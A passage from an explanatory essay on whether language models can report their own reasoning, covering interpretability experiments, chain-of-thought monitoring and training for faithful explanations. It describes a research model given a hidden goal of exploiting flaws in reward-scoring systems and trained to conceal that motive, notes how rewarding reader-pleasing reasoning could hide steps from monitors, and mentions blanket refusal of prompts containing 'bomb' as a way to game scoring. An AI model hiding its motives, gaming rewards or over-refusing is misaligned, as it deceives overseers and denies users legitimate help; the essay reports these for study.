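Karvonen and colleagues got better results by training models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved on the hint test and on new conversations from a different source. Results were weaker and mixed when the models were trained to explain their behaviour in their own words. An experiment can check a yes-or-no prediction, but for the written explanations, the models had to learn from accounts that the researchers considered likely to be partly wrong.

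### What a model can put into words

A model may be able to report some of what happens inside it more easily than the rest. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic summarised in *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's researchers looked for the part a model can report. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that, on average across a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. They could then list the words a model was ready to use at any moment, even if it never used them.

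In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" was high on the list. When the researchers replaced the pattern for soccer with the pattern for rugby, it answered "rugby".

In a similar experiment, the researchers split the model's representation of each idea into two parts. The part made of word patterns accounted for about 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. When they swapped only this part, the new idea was among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped only the rest. The model's reports therefore depend mostly on a small part of its activity.

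The model also uses the same patterns when it reasons. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers eight without mentioning a spider. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered six. So a model uses at least some of the ideas it could report.

Other tasks don't seem to depend on these patterns. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in Spanish. If a user had then asked which language it was using and why, its answer would not have come from what was guiding its writing.

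This may help explain the addition example, 36 + 59. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 appeared in that order, so it seems able to report the result of each step, but it may not be able to report the method it used. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that people could often report the results of their thinking but not the process. However, the researchers studying Claude did not test this idea on 36 + 59, and swapping patterns for small numbers often failed, so it isn't clear how much arithmetic these patterns carry. Their method also misses ideas that take more than one of the model's basic units of text to express.

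### Working for oneself and writing for a reader

A chain of thought can help the model work something out, as explaining does on the internal account, and it can help a reader understand the answer, as the social account requires. These purposes can conflict when developers decide what to reward in training.

Suppose a model solves an equation by trying 3, finding that it doesn't work, and then trying 5. A reader might prefer a version that goes straight to 5. If training rewards both correct answers and reasoning that readers like, the model could stop trying 3, but it would then get more equations wrong. It would score better by trying 3 without writing it down. The text would then look more competent but no longer show how the model reached the answer. This can happen only with steps the model can take internally, but the spider example and the sum with 21 and 42 show that models can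 take several.

Lindsey and colleagues describe a model in which training changed what it said without removing the motive behind it. Its developers had given it a hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the automated systems that score models' responses. They also penalised it for mentioning those flaws, and it learned to keep its motives secret when asked about them. Inside the model, a unit representing the flaws was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried. One of the flaws was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When the researchers suppressed the units related to the flaws, the chance that the model would begin such a verse fell from about 48 to 12 per cent. The developers wanted this model to be secretive, so this case doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

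One response is to leave the chain of thought out of the reward. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it couldn't train the chain of thought to follow its policies or users' preferences if it wanted to use that text to monitor the model. It showed users a summary instead of the full text. This separates the reasoning from what users see, but rewards for pleasing answers might still affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both.

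There is also a good case for training models to reason legibly. A doctor who can't follow a program's reasoning can't find the mistakes in it, even if it accurately records what the program did. Developers who reward only correct answers don't encourage a model to write reasoning that others can follow. STaR has this weakness because it retrains a model on reasoning that led to correct answers.

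Training can also reward explanations for being accurate rather than pleasing to a reader. Li et al. and Karvonen et al. both trained models on the results of experiments, so a model couldn't do well just by sounding plausible. *Self-CTRL* suggests scoring an explanation by how well someone else can use it to predict the model's behaviour. This would penalise GPT-5.2's principle about not taking active measures, but not "I carried the one". A model could also score well by behaving more simply, for example by refusing every prompt that contains the word "bomb".

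Developers could train a model's behaviour to match its explanations, as Li and colleagues propose. GPT-5.2's stated principle didn't describe what it did, but many people would think it a better rule than one that depends on the pedestrians' sex. Training the model to follow that principle would make the same explanation more accurate.

Anthropic researchers studying reportable patterns found some evidence that teaching a model what to say to others can also change how it behaves when nobody asks it to explain itself. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better in the same situations even without the interruption. Patterns for words such as "honest" appeared in its internal activity, and removing them largely undid the improvement.

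Li and colleagues still warn that people may rely too heavily on models' accounts of themselves, and recommend checking those accounts by experiment when the stakes are high. Karvonen and colleagues say that investigating one behaviour costs about one or two dollars. A developer who wants to know why a model keeps misreading a function can easily afford that, but a company couldn't pay it for every answer its chatbot gives.
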